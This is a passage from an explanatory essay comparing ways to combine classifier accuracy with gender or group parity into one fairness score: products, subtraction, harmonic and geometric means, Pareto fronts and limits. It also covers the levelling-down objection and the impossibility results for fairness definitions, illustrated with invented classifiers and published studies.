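The correction for chance in adjusted parity, which turns A into 2A − 1 on a two-class test, gives the four classifiers 0.72, 0.68, 0.384 and 0. The coin flip loses its credit, and classifier 1 moves ahead of classifier 2. For two equally weighted groups, the rescaled score works out as:

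(2A − 1) × P = l² − (1 − h)²

This is the square of the worse-served group's accuracy minus the square of the better-served group's error rate. A gain for the better-served group reduces its error rate, so it always raises the score. The two classifiers that tied at 0.72 now score 0.64 and 0.54, in the right order. On two-class tests, the correction for chance also removes the reward for levelling down.

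This second repair depends on chance accuracy being exactly one half. If chance accuracy is c, the score falls as h rises above ½ + c, which is about 83% with three equally likely classes and 60% with ten. The repair also requires the parity term to use the original accuracies. With the doubled gap of the 2020 version of adjusted parity, classifier 1 scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and classifier 2 again scores higher, at 0.68.

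Rescaling alone also doesn't handle a rare class. The score of the classifier that never reports cancer would drop from 0.99 to 0.98, and it would drop to 0 only if the evaluator also used balanced accuracy.

### Is levelling down always a mistake?

Calling the reward for levelling down a defect assumes that equality isn't valuable enough to justify making some people worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers disagree about how valuable it is. Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). The objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, an outcome in which the better-off lose and nobody gains must be better in at least one respect, which critics find absurd.

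*The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) contains a minimal example with two people. In the first distribution, one person has a wellbeing of 2 and the other has 1. In the second, both have 1. If equality were the only thing of value, the second would be better overall, even though one person is worse off and nobody is better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply the objection to machine learning. They write that most work in the field treats fairness as reducing gaps between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible. Many of the resulting methods achieve equality by making every group, or just the better-served ones, worse off. They call this outlook "strict egalitarianism by default" because researchers adopt a demanding theory of equality without arguing for it. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality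 in Machine Learning Fairness?*, likewise finds that most research on fair machine learning appeals to equal distribution only implicitly. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell would instead set minimum rates that a classifier must reach for every group, so that developers have to raise the worst results.

This criticism applies well to A × P, because the score doesn't show whether a gap closed because women's results improved or because men's got worse. In cancer screening, worse results for men could mean missed tumours in men with no extra diagnoses in women.

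Egalitarians reply that equality can matter in itself even if, as the philosopher Larry Temkin wrote in 1993, "Equality is not all that matters." In the passage, which Gustafsson quotes, Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but that he would not blind anybody.

Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, explains the value of equality as a kind of fairness, on which it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. That description fits people of the gender that a classifier serves worse. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he also argues that the levelling down objection depends on a "person-affecting" view, which is roughly that one outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. People who think unfairness can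 be bad in itself have reason to reject that view.

The reply supports including parity in a score, but not the weight that A × P gives it. Gustafsson points out that even an egalitarian who values several things must limit the weight of inequality to avoid the objection. In his two-person case, the inequality must count for less than the unit of wellbeing that the better-off person would lose. For two equal groups, the corresponding limit is that the penalty must not exceed half the gap, which is the limit that separates Sen's product from A × P. Someone could therefore agree with Temkin about blindness and still prefer classifier 1 to classifier 2.

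A formula can also favour equality without ever penalising a gain. Broome's *Lessons from economics* sets out two separate conditions on a ranking of distributions. The ranking should be "increasing", so that a gain for one person with no loss to others is an improvement. To value equality, it should also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton condition, under which moving some wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided they don't change places. A × P satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition but isn't increasing.

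One of Broome's examples, which multiplies people's wellbeings in pairs and adds up the products, meets both conditions when wellbeing is positive. For the accuracies of two groups, the formula is h × l. It favours equal accuracies when the average is fixed, but lowering either accuracy never raises the score. Broome concludes that the levelling-down objection fails against theories of this kind, because levelling down raises none of the terms in the formula. On this account, the trouble with A × P comes from multiplying average accuracy by a term for the gap, and h × l avoids it by multiplying the two accuracies directly.

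Some economists would not see it as a problem that A × P can penalise gains at the top. *Efficiency Criteria and the Sen-type Social Welfare Function* describes the rule that any person's gain must raise welfare as a value judgement that not everyone accepts. Stark calls it "worrisome" that Sen's product rises with every increase in the top income. He proposes a formula that subtracts the stress people feel at earning less than others, and gives that stress an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. For two people, a higher top income lowers welfare once the weight exceeds two thirds. Near classifier 1, A × P makes the same trade-off as Stark's formula with a weight of 0.8, which is above that threshold. Stark suggests estimating the weight by asking people how they would trade income against stress, whereas the weight in A × P follows from the algebra and nobody has to justify it.

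His argument about incomes also applies imperfectly to classifiers. People often know that others earn more, but a patient may never learn that a screening program works better for the other gender. The case for equal treatment is stronger when a classifier allocates something scarce. Foulds and Pan ask whether a parent with one toy and two similarly behaved children should give it to the slightly better behaved child or have them take turns. Most parents would probably choose turns, and then one child gains what the other gives up. The same is true of limited college places. But when levelling down makes a classifier worse at detecting pain or cancer in men, women do not gain the correct diagnoses that men lose.

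## How does multiplying compare with other ways of judging both?

Instead of multiplying accuracy by parity, an evaluator can subtract the accuracy gap between men and women from average accuracy, take the harmonic mean of accuracy and parity, or report only worst-group accuracy, which is the lower of the two groups' accuracies. The table applies these rules to the four invented classifiers from the previous section. A is average accuracy, and P is one minus the accuracy gap. The headings give each classifier's accuracy for men and then for women.

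| Rule | Classifier 1 (95%, 85%) | Classifier 2 (84%, 84%) | Classifier 3 (98%, 62%) | Coin flip (50%, 50%) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, A × P | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2, 1, 3, coin |
| Accuracy minus gap | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 2, 1, coin, 3 |
| Harmonic mean, 2AP/(A + P) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 2, 1, 3, coin |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1, 2, 3, coin |

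The geometric mean, √(A × P), puts classifiers in the same order as the product, because taking square roots never changes which of two positive numbers is larger.

Only worst-group accuracy ranks classifier 1 above classifier 2. Classifier 1 is more accurate for both men and women, but under the other three rules its 10-point gap lowers its score by more than its extra accuracy raises it. Worst-group accuracy can't fall when men's results improve, so it never rewards levelling down. But it also doesn't rise when only the group with higher accuracy improves, so a classifier that was right 85% of the time for everyone would tie with classifier 1, despite being 10 points less accurate for men.

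Only subtraction puts the coin flip above classifier 3. The product equals accuracy − accuracy × gap, so it deducts only part of the gap that subtraction deducts in full. Classifier 3 has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.36, so the product deducts 0.288, leaving 0.512, and subtraction deducts 0.36, leaving 0.44. The coin flip has no gap and scores 0.50 under both rules. At high accuracy, the two rules give nearly the same score. For example, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.95 and a gap of 0.02 scores 0.931 with the product and 0.930 with subtraction.

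An evaluator can also give the gap a weight w and score each classifier as A − w × gap. With two equally large groups, a weight of one half gives worst-group accuracy, since the average minus half the gap is the lower of the two groups' accuracies. With any larger weight, lowering the better group's accuracy toward the other group's raises the score. Classifier 2 scores higher than classifier 1 when the weight is above 0.6, and the coin flip scores higher than classifier 3 when it is above about 0.83. Most published scores of this kind use a weight of 1.

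The harmonic mean agrees with the product on these four classifiers, but it penalizes a classifier more when one of the two numbers is much lower than the other. A classifier with accuracies of 85% for men and 55% for women has A and P both equal to 0.70. Its product is 0.49, just below the coin flip's 0.50, while its harmonic mean is 0.70, above the coin flip's 0.67.

### Scores that subtract

Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, tested programs that extract a person's spouse, occupation, birth date and birth place from Wikipedia sentences. The paper's Performance Parity Score is the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) minus the gap in F1 between sentences from articles about men and sentences from articles about women. Both the F1 score and the gap are averages over the four kinds of fact.

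In the main comparison of eight systems, F1 ranged from 0.882 to 0.913 and the average gender gap from 0.010 to 0.020. The Performance Parity Score ranked the systems in the same order as F1 alone, so the parity term made no difference to the ranking. Averaging also made the largest gap look smaller. This gap was for facts about spouses, where every system scored 2.4 to 4.1 points higher on men's articles.

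The paper's formula divides the gap by the number of groups, which would halve it, but the scores in the results tables subtract the whole gap. Subtracting half the gap would give a score close to the F1 of the worse-served gender, with little or no reward for levelling down.

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, only 1% of which showed blond men. Their AF metric is accuracy minus a gap, which depends on the kind of fairness the developer wants. When the aim is to help the worst-served group, AF is instead accuracy plus the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and hair colour.

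| Aim | AF, whole network trained with a fairness penalty | AF, only the last layer retrained, on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.914 − 0.499 = 0.415 | 0.892 − 0.107 = 0.785 |
| Accuracy parity | 0.914 − 0.049 = 0.865 | 0.900 − 0.003 = 0.897 |
| Highest worst-group accuracy | 0.910 + 0.393 = 1.303 | 0.898 + 0.803 = 1.701 |

Retraining the last layer ranks first in every row, but an AF of 0.865 means something different in each, and in the last row the maximum is 2. Mao and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each method the highest AF. AF treats one point of accuracy as equal to one point of gap, so this weighting affected how they trained the networks as well as how they ranked them.

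Other additive scores have adjustable weights. Bhattacharjee, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning*, compared speech recognition for typical speakers and for people born with a cleft lip or palate. Their Fairness Score is:

−α × (average error rate) − β × (gap in error rates)

The best possible score is 0. The published results are consistent with weights of about one half each, and at those weights one more point of error for typical speakers would raise the score by a quarter of a point if nothing else changed.

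The same study includes a case where a product would not work. On recordings in Kannada, an Indian language, the speech recogniser Whisper started with error rates of 108% for typical speech and 168% for cleft speech. (Error rates can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) Ordinary fine-tuning cut them to 3% and 76%. The gap grew from 59 to 72 points, but the score improved from −98.5 to −55.8, which seems right because both groups gained so much. With a product, the starting accuracy would be 1 − 1.08, or −0.08. Multiplying a negative accuracy by a smaller parity term brings it closer to zero, so a wider gap would have raised the score.

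### Scores that measure change from a baseline

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, used a metric called FATE, which they credit to an earlier paper on a method named FairAdaBN. It compares a new model with a baseline:

FATE = (A<sub>new</sub> − A<sub>base</sub>)/A<sub>base</sub> − λ × (G<sub>new</sub> − G<sub>base</sub>)/G<sub>base</sub>

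G is a gap, and λ is a weight set to 1. The baseline scores 0, and a positive score is supposed to mean a better balance of accuracy and fairness.

FATE is subtraction with a weight that depends on the baseline. For a given baseline, it ranks models by A − w × gap, where w is A<sub>base</sub>/G<sub>base</sub> when λ is 1. A nearly fair baseline therefore gives the gap a very large weight. Chiu and colleagues' baseline for diagnosing skin disease had an F1 of about 0.76 and a gap in true positive rates of 0.054, so one point of gap counted the same as 14 points of F1.

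A method called FairPrune got a positive FATE, 0.16, even though it made diagnosis worse for both genders. It lowered F1 from 0.760 to 0.724 for women and from 0.753 to 0.718 for men, but reduced the gap from 0.054 to 0.044. Among the invented classifiers, with classifier 1 as the baseline, the coin flip gets an even higher FATE of 0.56 because its accuracy is 44% lower and its gap is 100% lower. A classifier that was wrong about everyone would lower both by 100% and tie with the baseline at 0.

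Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, also measured change from a baseline, but they treated 0.5 as the lowest reasonable accuracy. They wanted to predict which patients would progress to kidney failure while reducing unfairness to several racial and ethnic groups. They express lost accuracy as a share of the distance from the baseline's accuracy down to 0.5, and remaining unfairness as a share of the baseline's unfairness. The user decides how much each share counts. If the shares count equally, a coin flip ties with the baseline, because it loses all the accuracy above 0.5 but also removes all the unfairness.

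Unlike an absolute gap, their measure of unfairness applies a penalty only if a group's true positive rate is below that of a chosen reference group.

### Harmonic and geometric means

In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) compared 28 ways of building a classifier. Such comparisons depend on two settings: the cut-off above which a score counts as a positive prediction, and the strength of any correction for unfairness. Their metric, fair efficiency, doesn't require choosing either. It is the harmonic mean of average performance and average parity, each taken over all settings. When AUC is the performance measure, they first rescale it to 2 × AUC − 1, so that guessing scores 0.

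The averages include settings that nobody would use. With a cut-off near 0, a lender would approve almost everyone, so approval rates would be nearly equal whatever the model had learned. Two of the fairness methods scored poorly because they produced fair results only over a narrow range of correction strengths. Jones and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily make those methods ineffective. A developer who found the right range could get a good classifier from a method with low fair efficiency.

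In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) combined a geometric mean with a harmonic mean. They gave language models hospital records and asked whether a patient needed emergency care or should receive opioid painkillers. Each case came in 12 versions that differed only in the patient's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. Five fairness scores, each from 0 to 1, compare the models' answers across versions. For example, one measures average differences between groups, and another measures whether answers are more erratic for some groups. The mFARM score is the geometric mean of the five, and the FAB-Score is the harmonic mean of mFARM and accuracy.

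The FAB-Score is meant to penalise models that give the same cautious answer to nearly every case, as many of the models tested did. But the harmonic mean it uses penalised them less than one might expect. The correct answer was yes in half of the emergency cases, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Mistral was 51.3% accurate with an mFARM of 0.916, while Qwen was 63.2% accurate with an mFARM of 0.690. Their FAB-Scores were almost the same, at 0.658 and 0.660.

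Adappanavar and colleagues chose the geometric mean because they hold that "fairness is not compensatory", meaning that success on one kind of fairness can't make up for failure on another. The geometric mean guarantees this only when one of the scores is zero, which makes the result zero. When the researchers removed most of the clinical detail from the emergency cases, Qwen's mFARM and FAB-Score both fell to 0.000. With full records, Qwen's five fairness scores were 0.63, 0.73, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.36, and its mFARM was 0.690. That is lower than the ordinary average of 0.74 but nearly twice the lowest score, so the two perfect scores did compensate for the weak one. Only using the lowest score as the overall score would prevent compensation altogether.

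Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, place such rules in one family, the generalised mean:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((v₁<sup>p</sup> + … + v<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>)/n)<sup>1/p</sup>

The ordinary average is the power mean with p = 1. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the minimum is the limit as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the more the smallest value counts. Han and colleagues mention a competition on detecting toxic comments that combined the results for different groups with p = −5.

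That competition averaged the groups' own scores. A generalised mean of men's and women's accuracies never falls when the better-served group improves, whereas a mean of A and P can, because P falls. With p = −5, the four classifiers score 0.89, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.50, so classifier 1 comes first. Unlike worst-group accuracy, this rule also gives some credit for improvements in men's results.

### An argument for adding

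The rules so far rest mostly on convenience. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues from first principles that accuracy and fairness should be added. The argument adapts a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining the preferences of different people. Kinney replaces the people with measures of accuracy and fairness, and uses three premises:

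1. For each measure, a utility function states how good each possible value is. It must rise with the measure, but it need not be a straight line.
2. When results are uncertain, people should compare options by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. This applies to each measure separately and to the overall judgement.
3. If two uncertain options have the same expected utility on every measure, they must be equally good overall.

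It follows that overall value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the utilities. Otherwise, there would be two uncertain options that matched on every measure but differed in overall value, contradicting premise 3.

Kinney defends premise 3 by imagining one person for each measure, who cares only about that measure. If none of these people minds which option is chosen, the group has no reason to mind. Kinney also considers an objection by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that the final outcomes matter too. One option might carry a risk of a very unfair result even though each imaginary person thinks the two options are equally good beforehand. Kinney replies that this objection has force when the utilities stand for the wellbeing of real people, but these people are imaginary. The reply is less convincing for a measure of gender parity, since a bad result means worse service for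 real women or men.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights or the shapes of the utility functions, and Kinney's own example shows how much they matter. It uses 7,212 predictions from Broward County, Florida, made by COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Kinney applied two measures of accuracy and one of equal opportunity, which was the gap between the error rates for Black defendants (nearly 44%) and others (29%). All three measures are 0 for a perfect program and negative otherwise, so Kinney first set each utility to one divided by the measure's distance from 0. That gave 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy and 6.90 for equal opportunity.

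On these figures, COMPAS gets its highest rating from someone who cares only about equal opportunity, although the program is notorious for unfairness to Black defendants. When Kinney replaced the equal opportunity utility with its logarithm, 1.93, the highest rating came from someone who cared only about one of the accuracy measures, even though the predictions had not changed. Kinney regards the weights and utility functions as matters for moral and political debate, and says the total is mainly useful for comparing algorithms.

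### Does a product satisfy the theorem?

At first sight the theorem rules out product scores. But the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(A × P) = log A + log P

Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of positive scores. So if the utility of accuracy is log A and the utility of parity is log P, an equally weighted sum of the two ranks classifiers exactly as A × P does. The product is therefore consistent with Kinney's conclusion as long as the results are known.

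The other rules in the first table pass in the same way. The harmonic mean ranks classifiers in the same order as −1/A − 1/P. Accuracy minus the gap is A + P − 1, and worst-group accuracy for two equal groups is A + P/2 − 1/2. So for known results, the theorem doesn't determine which of the four rules an evaluator should use.

Uncertainty makes a difference. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two classifiers and doesn't know how either will perform on its own patients. Each has two equally likely outcomes:

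| | First outcome | Second outcome | Average A | Average P | Average A × P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | A = 0.80, P = 1.00 | A = 0.60, P = 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Classifier Y | A = 0.80, P = 0.70 | A = 0.60, P = 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

X and Y offer the same chances of each accuracy and of each parity. Their expected utilities therefore match on both measures, whatever the utility functions, so by premise 3 they are equally good. Averaging the product scores ranks X above Y, which violates premise 3, while averaging the logarithms gives a tie, as the theorem requires.

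Kinney notes that a different premise, weak Pareto, would not require the overall value to be a sum. Under weak Pareto, an option only has to be better overall if it has higher expected utility on every measure. The average product also violates this premise. If Y's outcomes improve slightly, to A = 0.81 with P = 0.71 and A = 0.61 with P = 1.00, Y has higher expected utility than X on both measures, but its average product is 0.593, still below X's 0.61.

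An evaluator who accepts Kinney's premises can therefore rank known results by a product, but should average logarithms when results are uncertain. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a one-in-a-million chance of zero parity would make a classifier worse than a coin flip. Averaging logarithms would also be hard with adjusted parity, which can be zero or negative.

There is also a case for rejecting premise 3. X treats men and women equally when it works well, and Y does so only when it works badly, so someone who thinks parity matters more in an accurate classifier has a reason to prefer X. Kinney allows for such interactions by letting a utility function depend on several measures at once. But then A × P could be one of the utilities, and the theorem would no longer rule out averaging it.

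Kinney's disagreement with Adappanavar and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a geometric mean of five fairness scores gives the same ranking as the sum of the scores' logarithms, and is therefore also a sum in Kinney's sense. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so a very low score is hard to offset. Kinney's theorem allows that steepness but doesn't justify choosing it.

### Keeping accuracy and parity apart

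An evaluator can also leave the two numbers separate, for example by plotting every model by accuracy and parity and keeping only the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other model beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. Of the four classifiers, 1 and 2 are on the front. Classifier 3 is not, because both of them beat it on accuracy and parity. The coin flip is not on it either, because classifier 2 has equal parity and higher accuracy.

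The front still depends on what the axes measure. If they measure accuracy for men and accuracy for women, classifier 2 is no longer on the front, because classifier 1 is better for both groups, and classifier 3 is back on it, because it is the most accurate for men. A Pareto front for accuracy and parity can therefore include a classifier that is less accurate for both men and women than another on the same front.

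The Pareto front can also include models that a weighted sum would never select. Suppose three models have (A, P) scores of (0.80, 0.60), (0.60, 0.80) and (0.695, 0.695). All three are on the front. Whatever positive weights an evaluator gives to A and P, one of the two lopsided models has a higher weighted sum than the balanced one. The product ranks the balanced model first, with 0.483 against 0.480 for the other two.

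Many methods for reducing bias have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so each method produces a curve of models. Han and colleagues compare methods by the area under this performance–fairness curve, which avoids having to pick one setting for each method. But a method with the larger area can still be less fair at the accuracy a user needs, because two curves can cross. The area also doesn't show a user who needs only one model, such as a hospital, which one to choose from the curve.

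Han and colleagues also describe choosing the single model closest to the "Utopia point", which combines the best accuracy and the best fairness found among the candidates. Adding a candidate can move that point. Suppose one model has an A of 0.85 and a P of 0.75, and another has an A of 0.75 and a P of 0.83. The Utopia point is then 0.85 and 0.83, and the first model is closer to it, at a distance of 0.08 against 0.10. Adding a third model with an A of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and a P of 1.00 moves the point to 0.85 and 1.00. The second model is now the closest, although neither of the first two has changed.

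### Setting a limit on unfairness

Another approach is to set a limit on unfairness and choose the most accurate model that meets it. Nakamoto and colleagues distinguish this from a penalty, for which the user states how much accuracy they would give up to reduce unfairness. Every penalised model of the kind they study would also be chosen under some limit, but a regulator may find a limit easier to state and check.

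Besides scoring models by fair efficiency, Jones and colleagues looked for the most accurate model whose selection rates had a ratio above 0.8. On every dataset, that model used a fairness correction, though for some combinations of method and dataset they found no setting that met the limit. The chosen model was usually 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate uncorrected model. For predicting who survived the Titanic, where women's and men's survival rates differed enormously, it was 13 to 16 points less accurate.

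A limit doesn't take into account how far a classifier is above or below it. A maximum gap of 10 points selects classifier 1, but a maximum of 9 points selects classifier 2, which is worse for both genders. A limit also constrains only the measure it is set on. In the census data on income, one of Jones and colleagues' winning models had a selection-rate ratio of 0.92, well above the limit, but a gap of 32 points between men's and women's true positive rates.

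### Benchmark suites

Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, object to leaderboards that rank models by a single fairness score. They argue that different harms have no meaningful average, because how much each harm matters depends on how people will use the model. Their example is a program that captions photographs. Some blind users want captions to mention people's apparent gender because it gives useful social context. Transgender and non-binary people may object to a program guessing their gender at all. Averaging a test that rewards correct guesses with one that rewards not guessing would hide this conflict.

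Wang and colleagues instead propose benchmark suites, which are curated sets of tests that aim to cover the relevant harms and report each result separately. A suite also reduces the incentive to optimise one number, which can lead developers to reach parity by making results worse for the better-off group. Wang and colleagues also caution against simply replacing the score with a chart, because Pareto curves and radar plots can summarise results as arbitrarily as an average does, and even the order of the axes can have a large effect.

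Someone must still choose one model, or decide to use none. Wang and colleagues recommend that people with relevant expertise or experience discuss the results openly, with particular attention to groups that decision-makers have often ignored. They even accept a specialised leaderboard for a single, well-understood application, provided its makers say which values they put first. Discussion takes longer than reading off a score, and two panels could reach different decisions from the same results. A developer could also emphasise whichever tests favour its own model. For classifiers 1 and 2, though, a panel that saw men's and women's accuracies side by side would need very little discussion.

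## Does it matter which kind of parity goes into the score?

The choice of parity measure can decide which of two classifiers gets the higher score. In each of the two invented cases below, a program screens 100 women and 100 men for a job, and the parity term is one minus the gap between women and men.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

In the first case, half of the women and half of the men are qualified. The program rejects 20% of the qualified women, accepts 20% of the unqualified men and makes no other errors. It is therefore wrong about 10% of the women and 10% of the men, so accuracy is 0.90 for both, the accuracy gap is zero and the product is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90.

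The program's only mistakes are rejecting qualified women and accepting unqualified men. It accepts 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, so the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60. The true positive rates are 0.80 for women and 1.00 for men. Both gaps are 0.20, so with either one in the parity term, the score drops to 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

A program that misjudges 15% of qualified and 15% of unqualified applicants of each gender has no gender gap of any kind, so it scores 0.85 whichever parity measure is used. That is lower than the one-sided program's score with accuracy parity, but higher than its score with any other measure.

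### A perfect classifier in second place

In the second case, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfect classifier accepts exactly those people, so its accuracy is 1. Its selection rates differ by 0.20, so accuracy times demographic parity gives 1 × 0.80 = 0.80. Another classifier wrongly rejects a tenth of all the men and wrongly accepts a tenth of all the women. It accepts 50 of each, so its demographic parity is 1. Its accuracy is 0.90, so its score is also 0.90.

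| Rate compared in the parity term | Case one: one-sided program | Case one: even program | Case two: perfect classifier | Case two: equal-selection program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Selection rate | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| True and false positive rates (larger gap) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

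The second result holds for any difference in base rates. If the rates differ by d, a perfect classifier scores 1 − d. A program that changes just enough of the perfect classifier's decisions to equalize selection, half of them about men and half about women, is less accurate but scores higher, at 1 − d/2.

This outcome can be defended if the labels are biased, and the ten extra women were qualified while the ten rejected men were not. In that case the equal-selection program made no mistakes, and only demographic parity favoured it. But someone who distrusts the labels that much should also distrust the accuracy factor, which treats them as correct even though demographic parity ignores them.

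### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict in the first case was avoidable because the base rates were equal and the even program satisfied every definition of parity. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier usually can't satisfy them all.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds from one equation:

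FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The equation follows from counting cases in a group. True positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so multiplying the two gives the false positives' share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that is truly negative, gives the false positive rate.

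Suppose precision is 0.80 and the miss rate is 0.20 for both men and women, but the base rate is 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women. The false positive rates must then be 0.30 for men and 0.13 for women. With different base rates, precision, miss rates and false positive rates can all be equal across the two groups only if there are no false positives.

This explains the dispute over COMPAS, the program in Kinney's example that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, those base rates would make the false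 positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their miss rate was lower, which raised their false positive rate further.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They set three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: of the women given a probability of 0.7, 70% are truly positive, and likewise for men and for every other probability.
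2. Balance for the positive class: truly positive women and truly positive men get the same average probability.
3. Balance for the negative class: the same holds for truly negative women and men.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. A program that almost meets all three must have almost perfect predictions or almost equal base rates. The proof applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including human judgement. It doesn't cover demographic parity, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as a separate aim.

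Accuracy parity can conflict with equalized odds too. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, give an example with base rates of 50% and 10%. A true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.30 for both groups produce accuracies of 0.75 and 0.71. In general, when two groups share both rates, their accuracies differ by:

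(difference in base rates) × (TPR + FPR − 1)

The accuracy gap between the groups is zero if base rates are equal, or if the true and false positive rates add up to 1. Gupta and colleagues mistakenly describe the second case as random guessing. A classifier that is right about 90% of positives and 90% of negatives also meets this condition, and it is 90% accurate for any group. The conflict also disappears if the score uses balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on base rates. In their example, balanced accuracy is 0.75 for both groups.

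Even fair probabilities can produce a gap in precision between groups when they are turned into decisions. Everyone above a cut-off gets a yes, so precision is lower for a group whose probabilities lie mostly just above it. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show this with FICO credit scores, which predict whether borrowers will repay. The most accurate decision rule had an accuracy of 88.2%, but its precision was 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers. The best rule with equal precision for both groups had a precision of 0.91 and an accuracy of 86.8%.

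With precision in the parity term, the product rises from 0.78 to 0.87. But Benger and Ligett also required the share of refused applicants who would have repaid to be equal for both groups. That share rose from 20% for white applicants and 13% for Black applicants to 23% for both. A score based on precision would not reflect this deterioration.

### A budget for unfairness

The impossibility results say when perfect fairness is out of reach, but not how much unfairness remains. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an exact equation for that. It applies to predicted probabilities that are correct for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each gender. With women as the group of interest, it reads:

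B + C = MSE × (w₁ − w₀)

- B is error imbalance: how much higher women's predicted probabilities are than men's among people with the same true label.
- C is miscalibration: how much more often women are truly positive than men with the same predicted probability.
- MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0.
- w₁ and w₀ are the shares of women among people whose true label is positive and negative.

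B and C are sums that give more weight to labels and probabilities shared by many people of both genders. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If B and C are both zero, either the error is zero or women are equally common among positives and negatives. This is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

On this account, greater accuracy helps fairness overall, because a more accurate model has less total unfairness to divide between error imbalance and miscalibration. A change that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only shift unfairness from one to the other. If it shifts unfairness from error imbalance to miscalibration, a product score with equalized odds as its parity term would rise, because equalized odds measures error rates and not calibration.

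The same equation works for yes-or-no classifiers if each answer is replaced by the share of people given that answer who are truly positive. In the second hiring case, the perfect classifier has a budget of 0 and the equal-selection program has a budget of 0.018 in size. Accuracy times demographic parity ranks the two in the opposite order, but the equation doesn't include demographic parity.

The first hiring case shows a weakness in using a total. Base rates are equal, so the budget is zero, yet the one-sided program disadvantages women. B is −0.04 because women get lower predictions than equally qualified men. C is +0.04 because women are more often qualified than men with the same prediction. Both figures describe the same disadvantage, but they cancel because their signs are opposite. Elzayn and Goldin say that such offsets are arithmetic and don't imply ethical approval.

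They tested the identity on COMPAS data with four kinds of model. As they gave the models more information, error and total unfairness both fell, as the algebra requires. In a more informative test of existing methods for reducing bias, those that improved one fairness measure tended to worsen another, and they also increased total unfairness because they made predictions less accurate. A better parity term in a product score may therefore come with unfairness elsewhere that neither factor measures. The accuracy factor does not reliably indicate total unfairness either, because the identity uses squared error, not the share of correct answers.

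### How often do the measures disagree?

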